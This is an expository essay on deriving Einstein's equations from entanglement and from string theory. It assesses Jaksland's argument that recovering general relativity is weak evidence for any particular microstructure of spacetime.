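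The next term in the entropy might help to decide whether two counts describe the same states. Most approaches lead to S = A/4 + α ln(A/4) + …, and particular models seem to give different values of α. If the states are the same, the counts should agree on α, after allowing for differences in what the calculations hold fixed. The comparison could only be theoretical, because the correction is too small to measure. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun and α of about 1, it is about 177 in a total of 10⁷⁷.

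## Einstein's equations from entanglement

Jacobson's derivation of Einstein's equations from heat depends on the area law, which he suggested quantum entanglement might explain. Physicists have since derived the equations from entanglement in two ways. Jaksland uses both derivations to argue that general relativity is multiply realizable, because entanglement should occur in any quantum theory of gravity, whatever its microstructure.

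### The entropy of half a pair

Suppose that two spins are in a quantum state in which they always point in opposite directions, but neither direction is favoured. The pair is in a single definite state, so its entropy is zero. Someone who has only one of the spins, however, will find it up or down with equal probability. The entanglement entropy of a part of a system is the entropy of the part when one ignores the rest (with k = 1):

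S = −Σ p ln p

The p's are the probabilities of the part's possible states. For one spin of the pair, S = −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the quantum state favoured one outcome, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would be 0.33. In classical physics, a whole never has less entropy than one of its parts.

A Bell pair is two spins with an entropy of ln 2 each. A region that shares n Bell pairs with its surroundings has an entropy of n ln 2. *Holographic Entanglement and Emergent Gravity* (2026) explains that entanglement entropy is therefore, in effect, a count of Bell pairs.

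### Why the boundary matters

*Quantum Information Meets Quantum Matter* (2015) considers a block of L by L sites in a much larger grid of quantum systems. The block's maximum possible entropy is proportional to L², the number of sites. But if the grid is in its lowest-energy state, only nearby sites interact, and any excitation requires at least some fixed amount of energy, then the entropy is proportional to the length of the block's boundary, and so to L. This is called an area law because in three dimensions the boundary is an area.

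Interactions between neighbours mostly entangle neighbours. In a crude model, every site forms a Bell pair with one of its four neighbours. Only sites at the edge of a block can then have partners outside it. These make up 36 of the 100 sites in a 10 by 10 block, and 3,996 of the million in a 1,000 by 1,000 block. Real states are less simple, but *An improved 1D area law for frustration-free systems* (2011) cites a proof by Matthew Hastings that correlations in such systems decay exponentially with distance.

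In the vacuum, the lowest-energy state of quantum fields, the fields on the two sides of any imaginary surface are entangled, mostly through short waves close to it. The entropy of this entanglement is therefore proportional to the surface's area. Like Sakharov's sum over waves, it is infinite without a cut-off. Jacobson (2015) notes in *Entanglement Equilibrium and the Einstein Equation* that a cut-off near the Planck length would make it match the entropy of a black hole.

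### A spacetime and its boundary

In 1997 the string theorist Juan Maldacena conjectured that certain theories of gravity are equivalent to certain quantum field theories without gravity. The gravity theory describes spacetimes that, far from their centre, resemble anti-de Sitter space (AdS), the empty spacetime that Einstein's equations allow when the cosmological constant is negative. The field theory is a conformal field theory (CFT), which has no built-in scale. It is defined on the boundary of the spacetime, which has one dimension fewer than the interior. Physicists call the conjecture the AdS/CFT correspondence. The vacuum of the boundary fields corresponds to empty anti-de Sitter space, and some other states correspond to deformed versions of it. Our universe does not resemble anti-de Sitter space, since its cosmological constant appears to be positive.

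In 2006 Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi proposed a formula for the entanglement entropy of any region on the boundary:

S = Area/4G

(with ħ = 1). The area is that of a surface in the interior with the same edge as the region. It is the smallest such surface or, more generally, one whose area doesn't change to first order when the surface is shifted slightly. For a disc of radius R on the boundary of empty anti-de Sitter space, the surface is a hemisphere arching into the interior. The formula looks like the one for black holes, but it doesn't require a black hole.

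One can check the formula when the boundary has one dimension of space. The region is then an interval of length L, and the surface is a curve of length 2ℓ ln(L/ε), where ℓ is the curvature scale of the interior and ε is a small cut-off near the boundary. General relativity gives a central charge of C = 3ℓ/2G, as in Carlip's calculation, so the entropy is (C/3) ln(L/ε). Field theorists had found the same result in the 1990s without using gravity.

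The formula also suggests that entanglement holds space together. *A Review of the Holographic Relation between Linearized Gravity* (Jaksland 2017) describes this idea, which comes from Mark Van Raamsdonk. If the boundary is divided into two halves, the entropy of one half is proportional to the area of the surface that separates the two sides of the interior. If the entanglement between the halves were gradually removed, this area would shrink towards zero and the interior would pinch apart into two separate spaces.

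### From discs to field equations

The derivation relies on a theorem about entropy. Each possible state of a region is assigned a weight of −ln p, where p is its probability, so unlikely states have large weights. If the overall state then changes slightly and the weights are kept fixed, the change in the region's entropy nearly equals the change in the average weight, and the match improves as the change gets smaller. In the lopsided pair above, the weights are 0.105 and 2.303. Moving a probability of 0.01 from the likely outcome to the unlikely one raises the average weight by 0.0220 and the entropy by 0.0214. Physicists call this theorem the first law of entanglement because it resembles the relation between energy and entropy in thermodynamics, but it doesn't require equilibrium.

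Nobody can calculate the weights for most regions of a quantum field. For a ball in the vacuum of a conformal field theory, however, Horacio Casini, Marina Huerta and Robert Myers showed in 2011 that they amount to a weighted energy. The first law then becomes

δS = 2π ∫ [(R² − r²)/2R] δT_tt dV

where R is the ball's radius, r the distance from its centre and T_tt the energy density. Energy at the centre counts most and energy at the edge counts for nothing.

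Lashkari, McDermott and Van Raamsdonk (2013), in *Gravitational Dynamics From Entanglement "Thermodynamics"*, translate both sides of this equation into the geometry of the interior. For an interior with three dimensions of space, the balls are discs and the argument goes as follows:

1. Change the metric of empty anti-de Sitter space by a small unknown amount H, without assuming any equations for it.
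2. By the Ryu-Takayanagi formula, δS is the change in the hemisphere's area divided by 4G. The hemisphere may also move, but to first order that doesn't affect its area.
3. The energy density on the boundary is proportional to the value of H there, so the right side becomes an integral over the disc.
4. Require the two sides to match for discs of every size and position. This fixes only one combination of H's components.
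5. Require the same for the discs of every moving observer. This fixes the other components.

The conditions hold exactly when H satisfies the linearized Einstein equations, which keep only the terms proportional to H. These equations describe weak gravity, including faint gravitational waves.

Faulkner, Guica and colleagues (2013) explain in *Gravitation from Entanglement in Holographic CFTs* how conditions on whole hemispheres lead to an equation at each point. The mismatch between the two sides equals an integral over the space between the disc and the hemisphere, and the integrand measures how far H is from satisfying the equations. If the integral is zero for every hemisphere, the integrand must be zero everywhere. They also show that a different entropy formula leads to the linearized equations of a different theory of gravity.

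So far the interior contains no matter. In *Universality of Gravity from Entanglement*, Swingle and Van Raamsdonk (2014) add the entropy of the fields in the interior to the Ryu-Takayanagi formula, and the energy of those fields then acts as a source of gravity. They argue that all energy gravitates because everything in a region contributes to its entanglement entropy.

Unlike Jacobson's 1995 argument, this one takes both the entropy and the energy from a well-defined quantum theory, and physicists can prove the relation between them. But it gives only the linearized equations. For larger changes the first law becomes an inequality, with the entropy rising by no more than the weighted energy. Faulkner and colleagues doubted that such inequalities could determine the full equations, which depend on whatever other fields the interior contains.

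The more recent *Holographic Entanglement and Emergent Gravity* reports that physicists have extended the correspondence to the full nonlinear equations, and it reconstructs the interior from the boundary entropies. By contrast, *Derive Einstein equation from CFT entanglement entropy* (2025) describes the derivation as a long-unresolved problem, which it solves using regions that don't touch. Short-range correlations make the entropy between touching regions infinite, but it is finite between separated regions. *Entanglement first law for timelike entanglement entropy and linearized Einstein's equation* (2025) obtains the linearized equations from regions that extend in time. *Entropic Interpretation of Einstein Equation in dS/CFT* (2025) covers de Sitter space, which has a positive cosmological constant.

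### Small balls in equilibrium

Jacobson's newer argument needs neither anti-de Sitter space nor a boundary theory. It applies the weighted energy to small balls in spacetime itself, and assumes the following:

- Spacetime is a Lorentzian manifold with quantum fields on it.
- Vacuum entanglement gives every surface the same finite entropy η per unit area.
- At very short distances, the fields behave like a conformal field theory.
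- In the vacuum, the entropy of a small ball is at its maximum, compared with other states and geometries that give the ball the same volume.

The ball must be much larger than the Planck length but much smaller than any scale set by the curvature or the fields. In four-dimensional spacetime, with c = 1, the equations follow in five steps:

1. Choose a point and an observer there, and draw a ball of radius ℓ around it in the observer's space.
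2. Curvature gives the ball a smaller surface than a ball of the same volume in flat space. The difference is δA = −(4πℓ⁴/15) G_tt, where G_tt is the component of the Einstein tensor along the observer's time. The ball therefore loses an entropy of η(4πℓ⁴/15) G_tt.
3. Matter with energy density T_tt adds an entropy of (2π/ħ)(4πℓ⁴/15) T_tt, by the first law of entanglement.
4. At a maximum, a small change leaves the entropy the same to first order, so the gain and the loss must cancel. Hence G_tt = (2π/ħη) T_tt.
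5. This must hold for every observer at every point, so G_ab = (2π/ħη) T_ab.

The cosmological constant appears when the ball is compared with one in a uniformly curved spacetime instead of a flat one. As in Jacobson's 1995 derivation, the constant's value is undetermined and G = 1/(4ħη), so more vacuum entanglement per unit area means weaker gravity or, in Sakharov's terms, a stiffer space.

The surface of a ball of water with a radius of one metre is only about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ square metres smaller than it would be in flat space, but η is so large that this matters for the entropy. Putting half of a Bell pair into a ball adds ln 2 to its entropy, but confining the particle there takes an energy of at least about ħ/ℓ. Jacobson estimates that this energy shrinks the surface enough to remove about one unit of entropy, which offsets the ln 2.

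Holding the volume fixed is essential, because holding the radius fixed instead would make the change in area 5/3 as large, and the entropy would no longer agree with A/4ħG. Jacobson defends the choice partly by comparing it to ordinary thermodynamics, where a system in equilibrium minimizes its free energy at fixed volume. He also concedes that the form of the equations is unsurprising, for much the same reason as in Sakharov's derivation. The agreement between the value of G and the entropy of black holes is more telling.

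### Matter that causes trouble

The third step's formula for the weighted energy is exact only for conformal fields, but the fields we know have built-in scales, such as the mass of the electron. Jacobson conjectured that in a small enough ball these scales add only a term that is the same for all observers. The cosmological term can absorb this extra term.

Casini, Galante and Myers (2016), in *Comments on Jacobson's "Entanglement equilibrium and the Einstein equation"*, used the AdS/CFT correspondence to test the conjecture. The result depends on Δ, the scaling dimension of the quantity that breaks scale invariance. A quantity with dimension Δ grows by a factor of 2^Δ when all lengths are halved. For a ball of radius R, the entropy contains an energy term proportional to R⁴ and an extra term proportional to R^(2Δ). In small balls, the extra term is negligible if Δ is more than 2 but dominates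 if Δ is less than 2. With Δ = 1.5, for example, it is proportional to R³, so it doubles relative to the energy term each time the radius halves. Speranza (2016), in *Entanglement entropy of excited states in conformal perturbation theory*, found the same kind of term without relying on the correspondence.

One reply is that nature may contain no quantities with such low dimensions. Einstein's equations would then follow only for certain kinds of matter, which would limit what can realize them. Another is that the equations may hold in a broad class of states and fail in others. A third, suggested by Jacobson and developed by Speranza, is that the curvature of the comparison spacetime may depend on the size of the ball. Speranza finds that this should work over a wide range of sizes. The least ambitious reply is that the argument, like the derivation from the boundary, gives only the linearized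 equations.

Coherent states, the closest quantum counterparts of classical waves, are a more basic difficulty. An ideal laser beam is an example. A coherent state has energy but no more entanglement than the vacuum. According to Einstein's equations, its energy still shrinks the ball's surface, so the total entropy falls. The assumption that the vacuum has the most entropy allows this fall but doesn't require it. Jacobson accepts that the equations therefore don't seem to follow in full generality. This is a large gap, since laser light should gravitate as much as any other form of energy.

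As with the derivation from heat, a different entropy would give different equations. *Entanglement equilibrium for higher order gravity* (2016) extends the argument to theories with extra curvature terms, although *Equilibrium to Einstein* (2018) notes that in those theories the argument gives only the linearized equations.

### Does gravity emerge from an equivalent theory?

Jaksland reports that several philosophers, including Nicholas Teh and Dean Rickles, deny that the AdS/CFT correspondence could show that gravity emerges. Emergence holds in only one direction, whereas an exact equivalence holds in both. Sound, for example, emerges from the motion of molecules, but molecules don't emerge from sound. If the two theories describe the same physics, one can regard Einstein's equations as a rule about entanglement, but one can equally regard that rule as Einstein's equations. Sebastian de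 Haro concludes that "the presence of a duality precludes the phenomenon of emergence".

Jaksland accepts this but argues that multiple realizability doesn't require emergence. If a rule about entanglement is multiply realizable, and Einstein's equations are the same rule in different terms, then the equations must be multiply realizable too. Otherwise the same rule would be restricted to one physical kind under one description but not under the other.

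The inference is valid, but it may establish less than Jaksland wants. The first law of entanglement holds in every conformal field theory, whereas only some of these theories correspond to a smooth spacetime with Einstein's gravity. Casini and colleagues list the usual requirements, which include a very large central charge and strong interactions. A theory of light alone obeys the first law and meets neither requirement. So the first law has many realizers, but deriving Einstein's equations from it also requires the Ryu-Takayanagi formula, which has fewer.

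The boundary fields and the interior also don't count as two realizers of gravity if they are one system described in two ways, as with the three formulations of scalar-tensor gravity. Multiple realization would require several pairs of equivalent theories with different fields on their boundaries. String theorists have proposed many such pairs, but each would describe a different possible universe.

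Jaksland recognizes another limitation in that the correspondence comes from string theory. If the Ryu-Takayanagi formula held only there, this route to Einstein's equations would depend on a particular microstructure. Jaksland mentions signs that similar formulas hold in loop quantum gravity, group field theory and causal set theory, but calls them conjectural. Jacobson's second argument doesn't use the correspondence, so it matters more to the case.

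### How common are area laws?

Any quantum system with two or more parts can be entangled, but Jacobson's argument also requires the entropy to be proportional to area. The table shows how the entropy of a large block of side L depends on the state of the material around it.

| State | Entropy of the block |
|---|---|
| Lowest-energy state, with a minimum cost for excitations | proportional to L² |
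| Idealized metal at absolute zero, with electrons that don't interact | proportional to L² ln L |
| Warm material in equilibrium | proportional to L³ |
| State chosen at random | proportional to L³ |

*Sufficient Condition for Entanglement Area Laws in Thermodynamically Gapped Spin Systems* (2014) describes the states that obey an area law as a set of measure zero among all possible states, so the probability of picking one at random is zero. We often meet them in practice because, as *Entanglement susceptibility* (2012) explains, the universe is fairly cold and its interactions are local. Even then, the review *Area laws for the entanglement entropy* (2008) notes that systems at a critical point in two or more dimensions may obey an area law or violate it.

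Jaksland argues that the area law is common enough in systems with many parts for us to expect it in quantum gravity. But most of the evidence comes from materials in which each part interacts only with its neighbours. To use this evidence, we must already know which parts are neighbours, and that is a large part of what a theory without fundamental space has to explain. Jaksland also cites experiments in which small parts of an isolated quantum system settle into equilibrium. These support the idea that small regions reach equilibrium, but not an area law, because a warm system in equilibrium has entropy proportional to its volume.

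Some physicists try to derive Einstein's equations without first assuming a space. According to *The Information Locally Stored in Quantum Fields* (2026), a discrete version of Jacobson's argument applies to collections of quantum systems whose state obeys an analogue of the area law. In principle, both a geometry and equations compatible with Einstein's then follow. The thesis also suggests treating the distance between two systems as a function of how entangled they are, so that entanglement would determine which systems are neighbours. Very different systems could obey the analogue of the area law, since it concerns only their pattern of entanglement, but almost all of their possible states would violate it.

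## String theory: what recovering general relativity shows about microstructure

Physicists can derive Einstein's equations from quantum fields, heat or entanglement while assuming little about what spacetime is made of, whereas string theorists derive them from a definite microstructure. Many string theorists take this as evidence that they are on the right track, and Edward Witten has described the theory as predicting gravity. Jaksland argues that the evidence is much weaker than they think.

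### A string in a curved spacetime

String theory replaces particles with tiny strings, whose different vibrations correspond to different particles. One vibration is a massless spin-2 particle, the graviton. As a string moves, it sweeps out a surface in spacetime called its worldsheet, much as a moving point traces a line. Two coordinates, τ and σ, label the points of the worldsheet, and X gives the position of each point in spacetime. The string's action is

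S = −(T/2) ∫ dτ dσ g_μν(X) (∂_τX^μ ∂_τX^ν − ∂_σX^μ ∂_σX^ν)

where T is the string's tension. The metric g_μν describes the background, which is the spacetime the string moves through. At this stage it can be any metric at all. Huggett and Wüthrich (2020), in *The 'emergence' of spacetime in string theory*, describe how Einstein's equations follow:

1. Treat the worldsheet as a small two-dimensional spacetime and X as a field that lives on it. The background metric then acts as the strength of the field's interactions with itself.
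2. Notice a symmetry. If one stretches the worldsheet's own metric by a different amount at each point, the action stays the same. Physicists call this Weyl symmetry.
3. Require the quantum theory to keep the symmetry, because the theory is inconsistent without it.
4. Calculate the quantum corrections in powers of ℓ²/r². Here ℓ is the string length, which the tension fixes, and r is the background's radius of curvature. In most backgrounds, the corrections make the interaction strength depend on the scale at which one examines the worldsheet, and this breaks the symmetry.
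5. Keep only the backgrounds in which this doesn't happen.

For the simplest kind of string, with no other fields present, the condition is

ℓ²R_μν + terms in ℓ⁴ and higher powers = 0.

To lowest order, the Ricci tensor R_μν must be zero, which is Einstein's equation for empty space without a cosmological constant. If the background also contains other fields made of strings, the condition becomes Einstein's equations with those fields as sources. The method is again the renormalization group, and an allowed background is a fixed point, like a fluid at its critical point.

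A background can fail if, for example, two of its dimensions form a sphere. Suppose the sphere's radius r is 10ℓ. Each time one zooms out on the worldsheet by a factor of about 2.7, r² falls by ℓ², from 100ℓ² to 99ℓ², then to 98ℓ² and so on. The sphere therefore has no definite size, and the theory breaks the symmetry unless another field compensates.

The approximation works wherever spacetime is nearly flat over distances of about ℓ, which physicists usually take to be within a few orders of magnitude of the Planck length. If ℓ is 10⁻³² metres, the corrections at the horizon of a solar-mass black hole are about one part in 10⁷¹. The derivation therefore gives the full equations even for strong gravity, whereas the first law of entanglement gives only the linearized ones.

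### Why it takes a string

The symmetry in the second step exists only because a worldsheet has two dimensions. Stretching all lengths on it by a factor of s multiplies its area by s² and divides the squared rates of change in the action by s², so the two effects cancel. The length of a particle's one-dimensional path grows only by s, and the three-dimensional volume that a vibrating membrane sweeps out grows by s³. Neither factor cancels the s², so a similar argument isn't available in those cases. A particle can travel through any curved spacetime without inconsistency, whether or not the spacetime obeys Einstein's equations. *String theory* (2011) describes the requirement as a new principle with no analogue in particle mechanics, and notes that it gives the same lowest-order equations in every version of string theory.

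String theory's derivation of general relativity depends on its particular microstructure, unlike Jacobson's derivation from heat, which would work for any microstructure with the right entropy. But that microstructure also brings its own problems.

In flat spacetime, the same symmetry requires 26 spacetime dimensions for the simplest string and ten for strings with supersymmetry. We observe four, so string theorists suppose that the rest are curled up too small to notice. The sizes of the curled-up dimensions then act as extra fields in the four large ones. Something must hold these sizes steady, or the strength of gravity would vary from place to place, as it does in scalar-tensor theories.

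Huggett and Wüthrich discuss two objections by the physicist Lee Smolin. The simplest string theory contains a tachyon, a particle that makes the theory unstable. Supersymmetry removes the tachyon, but nobody had shown that the supersymmetric theory exists in backgrounds that change over time, as our expanding universe does. Huggett and Wüthrich accept both points and treat the derivation of general relativity as evidence that a fuller one is possible.

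The argument assumes a spacetime for the string to move in. Huggett and Wüthrich reply that the curvature of this spacetime is itself made of strings. Suppose a string moves in flat spacetime, with metric η, through a coherent state of gravitons. Each graviton contributes a factor to the string's quantum amplitude, and summing over every possible number of gravitons gives exactly the amplitude for a string in a spacetime with metric η + s, where s describes the gravitons. The two situations are equivalent in the theory. One could also start from a different metric and let the gravitons make up the difference, because only the total affects any prediction. They conclude that no part of the metric is simply given.

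Huggett and Wüthrich acknowledge that this works fully only when gravity is weak, since the concept of a graviton depends on that approximation. The string theorists they consulted all thought that a strong gravitational field corresponds to some state of strings, but nobody understands what kind of state. Every calculation must also begin with some classical spacetime, even if the choice is arbitrary, and Huggett and Wüthrich admit that the theory leaves unclear what such a spacetime arises from.

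Huggett and Wüthrich have a separate reason to think that the background isn't the spacetime we observe. If one dimension is a circle, a string theory in which the circle's radius is ten string lengths makes the same predictions as one in which the radius is a tenth of a string length. They infer from this equivalence, called T-duality, that the background has no definite radius, whereas the space we observe does.

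### Jaksland's argument

Recovering general relativity matters so much partly because there are few other tests. Crowther (2025) points out in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* that the search for quantum gravity has come mostly from theoretical and philosophical concerns, not from observations that current theories fail to explain. In *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity* (2017), Crowther also argued that part of what makes a theory one of quantum gravity is that general relativity can be reduced to it.

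For Jaksland, a theory recovers general relativity if one can derive Einstein's equations as its approximate dynamics in some limit. The question is whether such a theory must be at least partly true.

Jaksland doesn't think that comparing strings, spin networks and causal sets settles whether general relativity is multiply realizable, even if all three lead to it and are very different. In Jaksland's example, a friend brings home a dog, a chimpanzee and Jack, who differ in many ways but are all mammals. The three approaches might likewise share a less obvious feature that is responsible for their success. A theory would then need that feature to recover general relativity, and so would be right about something. The approaches are also unfinished, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it isn't clear that all of them recover general relativity.

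Jaksland therefore looks at how the equations arise:

1. One can derive Einstein's equations from the quantum corrections of fields, from a balance of heat and entropy at horizons, or from the first law of entanglement.
2. Many different microstructures could supply these ingredients.
3. So many different microstructures could recover Einstein's equations.
4. So a theory can recover them and be completely wrong about the microstructure.

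A theory that contradicts general relativity where we have tested it is wrong, so Jaksland does not say that recovery is irrelevant. But recovering general relativity gives us no reason to believe one theory that does so over another.

### Putting numbers on it

Jaksland also makes the point with Bayes's theorem. Let T be the claim that a certain theory is true, and R the claim that the true theory is one that recovers general relativity. Then

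P(T | R) = P(R | T) P(T) / P(R)

Suppose that we give string theory a probability of 0.1 before considering recovery, and that it certainly recovers general relativity, so P(R | T) = 1. Its probability after considering recovery then depends on P(R), the total probability we give to theories that recover general relativity, including string theory.

| P(R) | Share of the rival theories, by credence, that recover general relativity | String theory's probability afterwards |
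|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 |

If a fifth of our credence lies on theories that recover general relativity, learning that string theory recovers it makes string theory five times as probable. If four fifths does, string theory's probability rises by only a quarter of its original value, and if every rival would also recover general relativity, it doesn't rise at all. Multiple realizability is a reason to think that the share is large and the gain therefore small.

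The formula is sound, but R is an odd thing to learn. Observers have confirmed general relativity so well that everyone already expects the true theory to recover it. On that reading P(R) was close to 1 all along, and string theory should gain almost nothing. What physicists learned in the 1970s was that this particular theory, which they had developed to describe the strong nuclear force, contains gravity. How much that should impress us depends on the chance, f, that a false theory would do the same:

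P = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f)

The result is 0.5 if f is 1/9 and 0.125 if f is 7/9. These are the same as Jaksland's two figures, so the argument still holds after the change.

Nobody knows f, however. Most of the possible rivals are theories that no one has thought of, and physicists have no agreed way to spread probability over them. Someone who divides the possibilities into strings, spin networks, causal sets and "something else" might give each a probability of a quarter. Someone else might split "something else" into a thousand kinds and give all 1,003 possibilities the same probability, which leaves about 0.001 for strings. The numbers can therefore show whether an argument raises or lowers the probability of string theory, but not how probable the theory is.

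### Any theory with a graviton

A result from particle physics suggests that f may be large, at least among theories with a graviton. Weinberg's 1964 proof that gravity acts equally on all forms of energy, which Carlip mentioned, starts with collisions in which a particle also emits a graviton of very low energy. Observers in relative motion agree about the probability of such an event only if

sum of Fp before the collision = sum of Fp after it

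where p is a particle's energy and momentum, and F is the strength with which it interacts with gravitons. Suppose that an electron bounces off a proton. The proton loses whatever energy and momentum the electron gains, so the condition reduces to

(F_electron − F_proton) × (change in the electron's energy and momentum) = 0.

Either the two strengths are equal or the electron is not deflected. Since particles do deflect one another, gravity must act on all of them with the same strength. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) emphasizes that this argument derives the equivalence principle, which Einstein had to assume, from special relativity and quantum mechanics.

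The argument is incomplete for objects with internal energy levels, such as atoms. Matsui (2026), in *Soft graviton theorems and the quantum equivalence principle*, shows that it fixes how gravity acts on an atom that stays in one level but doesn't constrain jumps between levels of different energy without further assumptions. An experiment on falling rubidium atoms found no sign of such an effect down to about five parts in a hundred million.

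A second argument leads from gravitons to Einstein's equations. Deser (1970), in *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance*, gives a compact version of it:

1. Start with a massless spin-2 field φ in flat spacetime, and let the energy and momentum of matter be its source.
2. The left side of the field's equation has zero divergence as a matter of mathematics, so the source must conserve energy and momentum.
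3. Matter alone doesn't, because it exchanges energy with the field. So add the field's own energy and momentum to the source.
4. This changes the field's equation, and the new terms carry energy and momentum too. Add those as well, and continue without end.
5. The series adds up to Einstein's equations for the metric η + φ. All matter now moves according to this metric, and nobody can observe the flat one.

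Deser found variables in which a single added term does the work of the whole series.

The derivation may be less inevitable than it looks. Linnemann, Smeenk and Baker (2024), in *GR as a classical spin-2 theory?*, object that physicists have many expressions for the field's energy and momentum, and that the theory of the free field gives no good reason to choose the one that leads to general relativity. They suspect that physicists can complete the derivation because they already know the result they want. *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions* (2014) confirms that different choices lead to different theories, including a close relative of general relativity in which the metric can't change the volume of a region of spacetime. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) finds other possibilities in more than four dimensions.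 String theory has more than four, but the extra possibilities matter little at low energies, where, according to *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014), general relativity is the only theory of an interacting massless particle of this kind.

Huggett and Wüthrich ask whether it is still remarkable to find gravity in string theory if every theory with a graviton leads to Einstein's equations. They answer that the worldsheet derivation is an important check, since the vibrations that look like gravitons might have turned out not to behave like them. They also find it puzzling that a symmetry of spacetime and a symmetry of the worldsheet should lead to the same equations. Linnemann and colleagues likewise think that the worldsheet derivation is better evidence than the graviton that string theory contains gravity.

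This is a fair defence of string theory's consistency, but it doesn't answer Jaksland. The graviton argument gives string theorists another way to recover general relativity, and any rival theory with a graviton can use the same argument, much as xenon and a magnet share a critical exponent because they share a few general features.

### Silence about microstructure

Jaksland's second step, that many microstructures could supply the ingredients, is the weakest. A derivation that doesn't mention strings is compatible with many microstructures, but it doesn't follow that many of them exist. A proof about all even prime numbers need not mention 2, yet 2 is the only even prime. To show that horizon entropy or a graviton is multiply realizable, somebody has to identify at least two microstructures that have it.

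Black hole entropy is one candidate for multiple realization. Several approaches make it proportional to area, though they may agree because they describe the same thing. The Weinberg–Witten theorem, however, excludes many ways of building a graviton. Schneider's *Spacetime emergence* mentions another possible restriction from the swampland programme, in which physicists ask which low-energy quantum field theories could come from a complete theory that includes gravity. If very few could, most of the microstructures that seem possible to Jaksland would fail for reasons that don't appear in any low-energy derivation. String theorists developed this programme, but its central question applies to any theory of quantum gravity.

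Like string theory, Jaksland's cases all assume a Lorentzian manifold, which limits the multiple realizability they establish. Huggett and Wüthrich point out that deriving Einstein's equations explains how gravity emerges in string theory, not how spacetime does. Schneider adds that the equations govern spacetime locally and leave much of its overall shape open, including whether space is finite or infinite. One could therefore recover Einstein's equations without explaining the large-scale structure of our universe.

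This affects the size of f. A false theory that starts with a manifold and quantum fields may yield Einstein's equations fairly easily. Getting them is much harder for a false theory that starts with a bare ordering of events, as causal set theory does, because the theory must first produce something like a smooth spacetime. If anyone recovered general relativity from causal sets, that would then be stronger evidence for causal set theory than the same recovery is for string theory.

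### One closed box

In the first sections, anyone could open the relay box and the water box, both parity machines, and see that one table has two realizers. A philosopher of quantum gravity has only one box and can't open it. One theorist thinks it contains relays, another thinks it contains water, and both predict every movement of the pointer. At most one of them is right, so their disagreement shows that the evidence doesn't settle which realizer the box has, not that the table has two.

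Philosophers of science call this underdetermination of theory by evidence. It concerns what we can know, whereas multiple realizability concerns which things could have a property. *The emergence of spacetime* similarly distinguishes rival theories from the many microscopic configurations within one theory. Most of Jaksland's realizers belong to rival theories, so his case seems closer to underdetermination than to Putnam's octopus example, in which both realizers would exist.

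This casts more doubt on the label "multiple realizability" than on the conclusion. The possibility that another theory also recovers general relativity is enough to make us doubt that recovering it supports string theory. Multiple realizability still adds something to the usual worry about underdetermination. A critic can always say that some unknown theory might fit the evidence equally well, and scientists rightly ignore this until somebody suggests one. But if Einstein's equations depend only on a few general features, we have reason to expect such theories before anyone has written them down.

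The underdetermination might also be temporary. String theory predicts corrections to Einstein's equations at short distances, and other microstructures would presumably predict different ones. Two theories that agree in the limit could be easy to tell apart at short distances, if experiments could reach that scale. Jaksland's conclusion is about what we can learn from the limit alone.

### Dawid: evidence without experiments

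In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid defends string theorists' confidence in their theory. He accepts that no experiment has tested it but argues that three other considerations can support it. The first is that physicists have searched hard and found no real alternative. The second is that earlier theories in particle physics that were in a similar position, such as the one that included the Higgs particle, later passed their tests. The third is that string theory explains things nobody designed it to explain, and gravity is the best example.

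With Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, Dawid later put the first consideration into Bayesian form. Failing to find alternatives is evidence that there are few, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be true. Suppose that there are either two theories that would fit all the evidence or a hundred, that both numbers are equally likely, and that string theory is as likely to be true as any other on the list. Its probability is then about 0.26. Now suppose that physicists would fail to find a rival 80% of the time if there were two theories, but only 10% of the time if there were a hundred. After the failure, string theory's probability rises to about 0.45. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

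Jaksland's argument affects the starting probabilities. If Einstein's equations are easy to realize, it should seem much more likely that there are a hundred theories than two. At odds of nine to one in favor of a hundred, string theory starts with a probability of about 0.06, and the failed search raises it to 0.24. That is an increase by a larger factor than before in this example, but the resulting probability is lower.

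Dawid can reply that a rival to string theory must do more than recover general relativity. It must also accommodate the known particles and forces and remain consistent at the highest energies. Sakharov's derivation from quantum fields and Jacobson's from horizons yield equations, not complete theories, so they don't count as rivals. This is a good reply to anyone who counts each generic derivation as a rival, but it does less to show that physicists have searched thoroughly for alternatives. Loop quantum gravity and causal set theory already exist, and it's hard to say how thoroughly physicists have looked for others when so many of those looking have worked on strings. A failed search also tells us little about theories that might require ideas nobody has yet had.

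### Black holes in the laboratory

Some media imitate a curved spacetime. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that sound in a moving fluid behaves like a field near a black hole. Sound waves in a stream with speed v and speed of sound c follow the paths that light would follow in a spacetime whose metric, apart from an overall factor, is

ds² = −c² dt² + (dx − v dt)²

If sound travels at 340 metres per second through a stream that speeds up to 400, a shout aimed upstream in the fastest part moves downstream at 60 metres per second. The place where the stream reaches 340 is a horizon for sound. Unruh predicted that such a horizon would emit faint thermal sound, as Hawking had predicted that black holes emit thermal radiation, including light. Jeff Steinhauer and colleagues created a sound horizon in a gas of rubidium atoms less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and reported in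 2019 that the sound it emitted had the predicted temperature.

Although these systems actually exist, by Jaksland's definition they aren't the realizers of general relativity that the argument needs, because the metric for sound obeys the equations of a fluid. An experimenter can give this metric almost any shape by changing the flow, whereas Einstein's equations would tie its curvature to the energy present. The metric isn't spacetime on Knox's definition either, since it governs only the sound and not the experimenter's clocks and lasers.

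They do realize the weaker role of a field that moves as if in a curved Lorentzian spacetime with a horizon. Thermal radiation is part of that role. As Visser argued, the radiation doesn't depend on which equations the metric obeys, so the prediction carries over from black holes to moving fluids, just as the direction of heat flow carries over from gases to spins. The entropy does depend on those equations and doesn't carry over in the same way. Nobody has yet built a medium whose metric obeys Einstein's equations, and the only known system whose metric does is the spacetime we live in.
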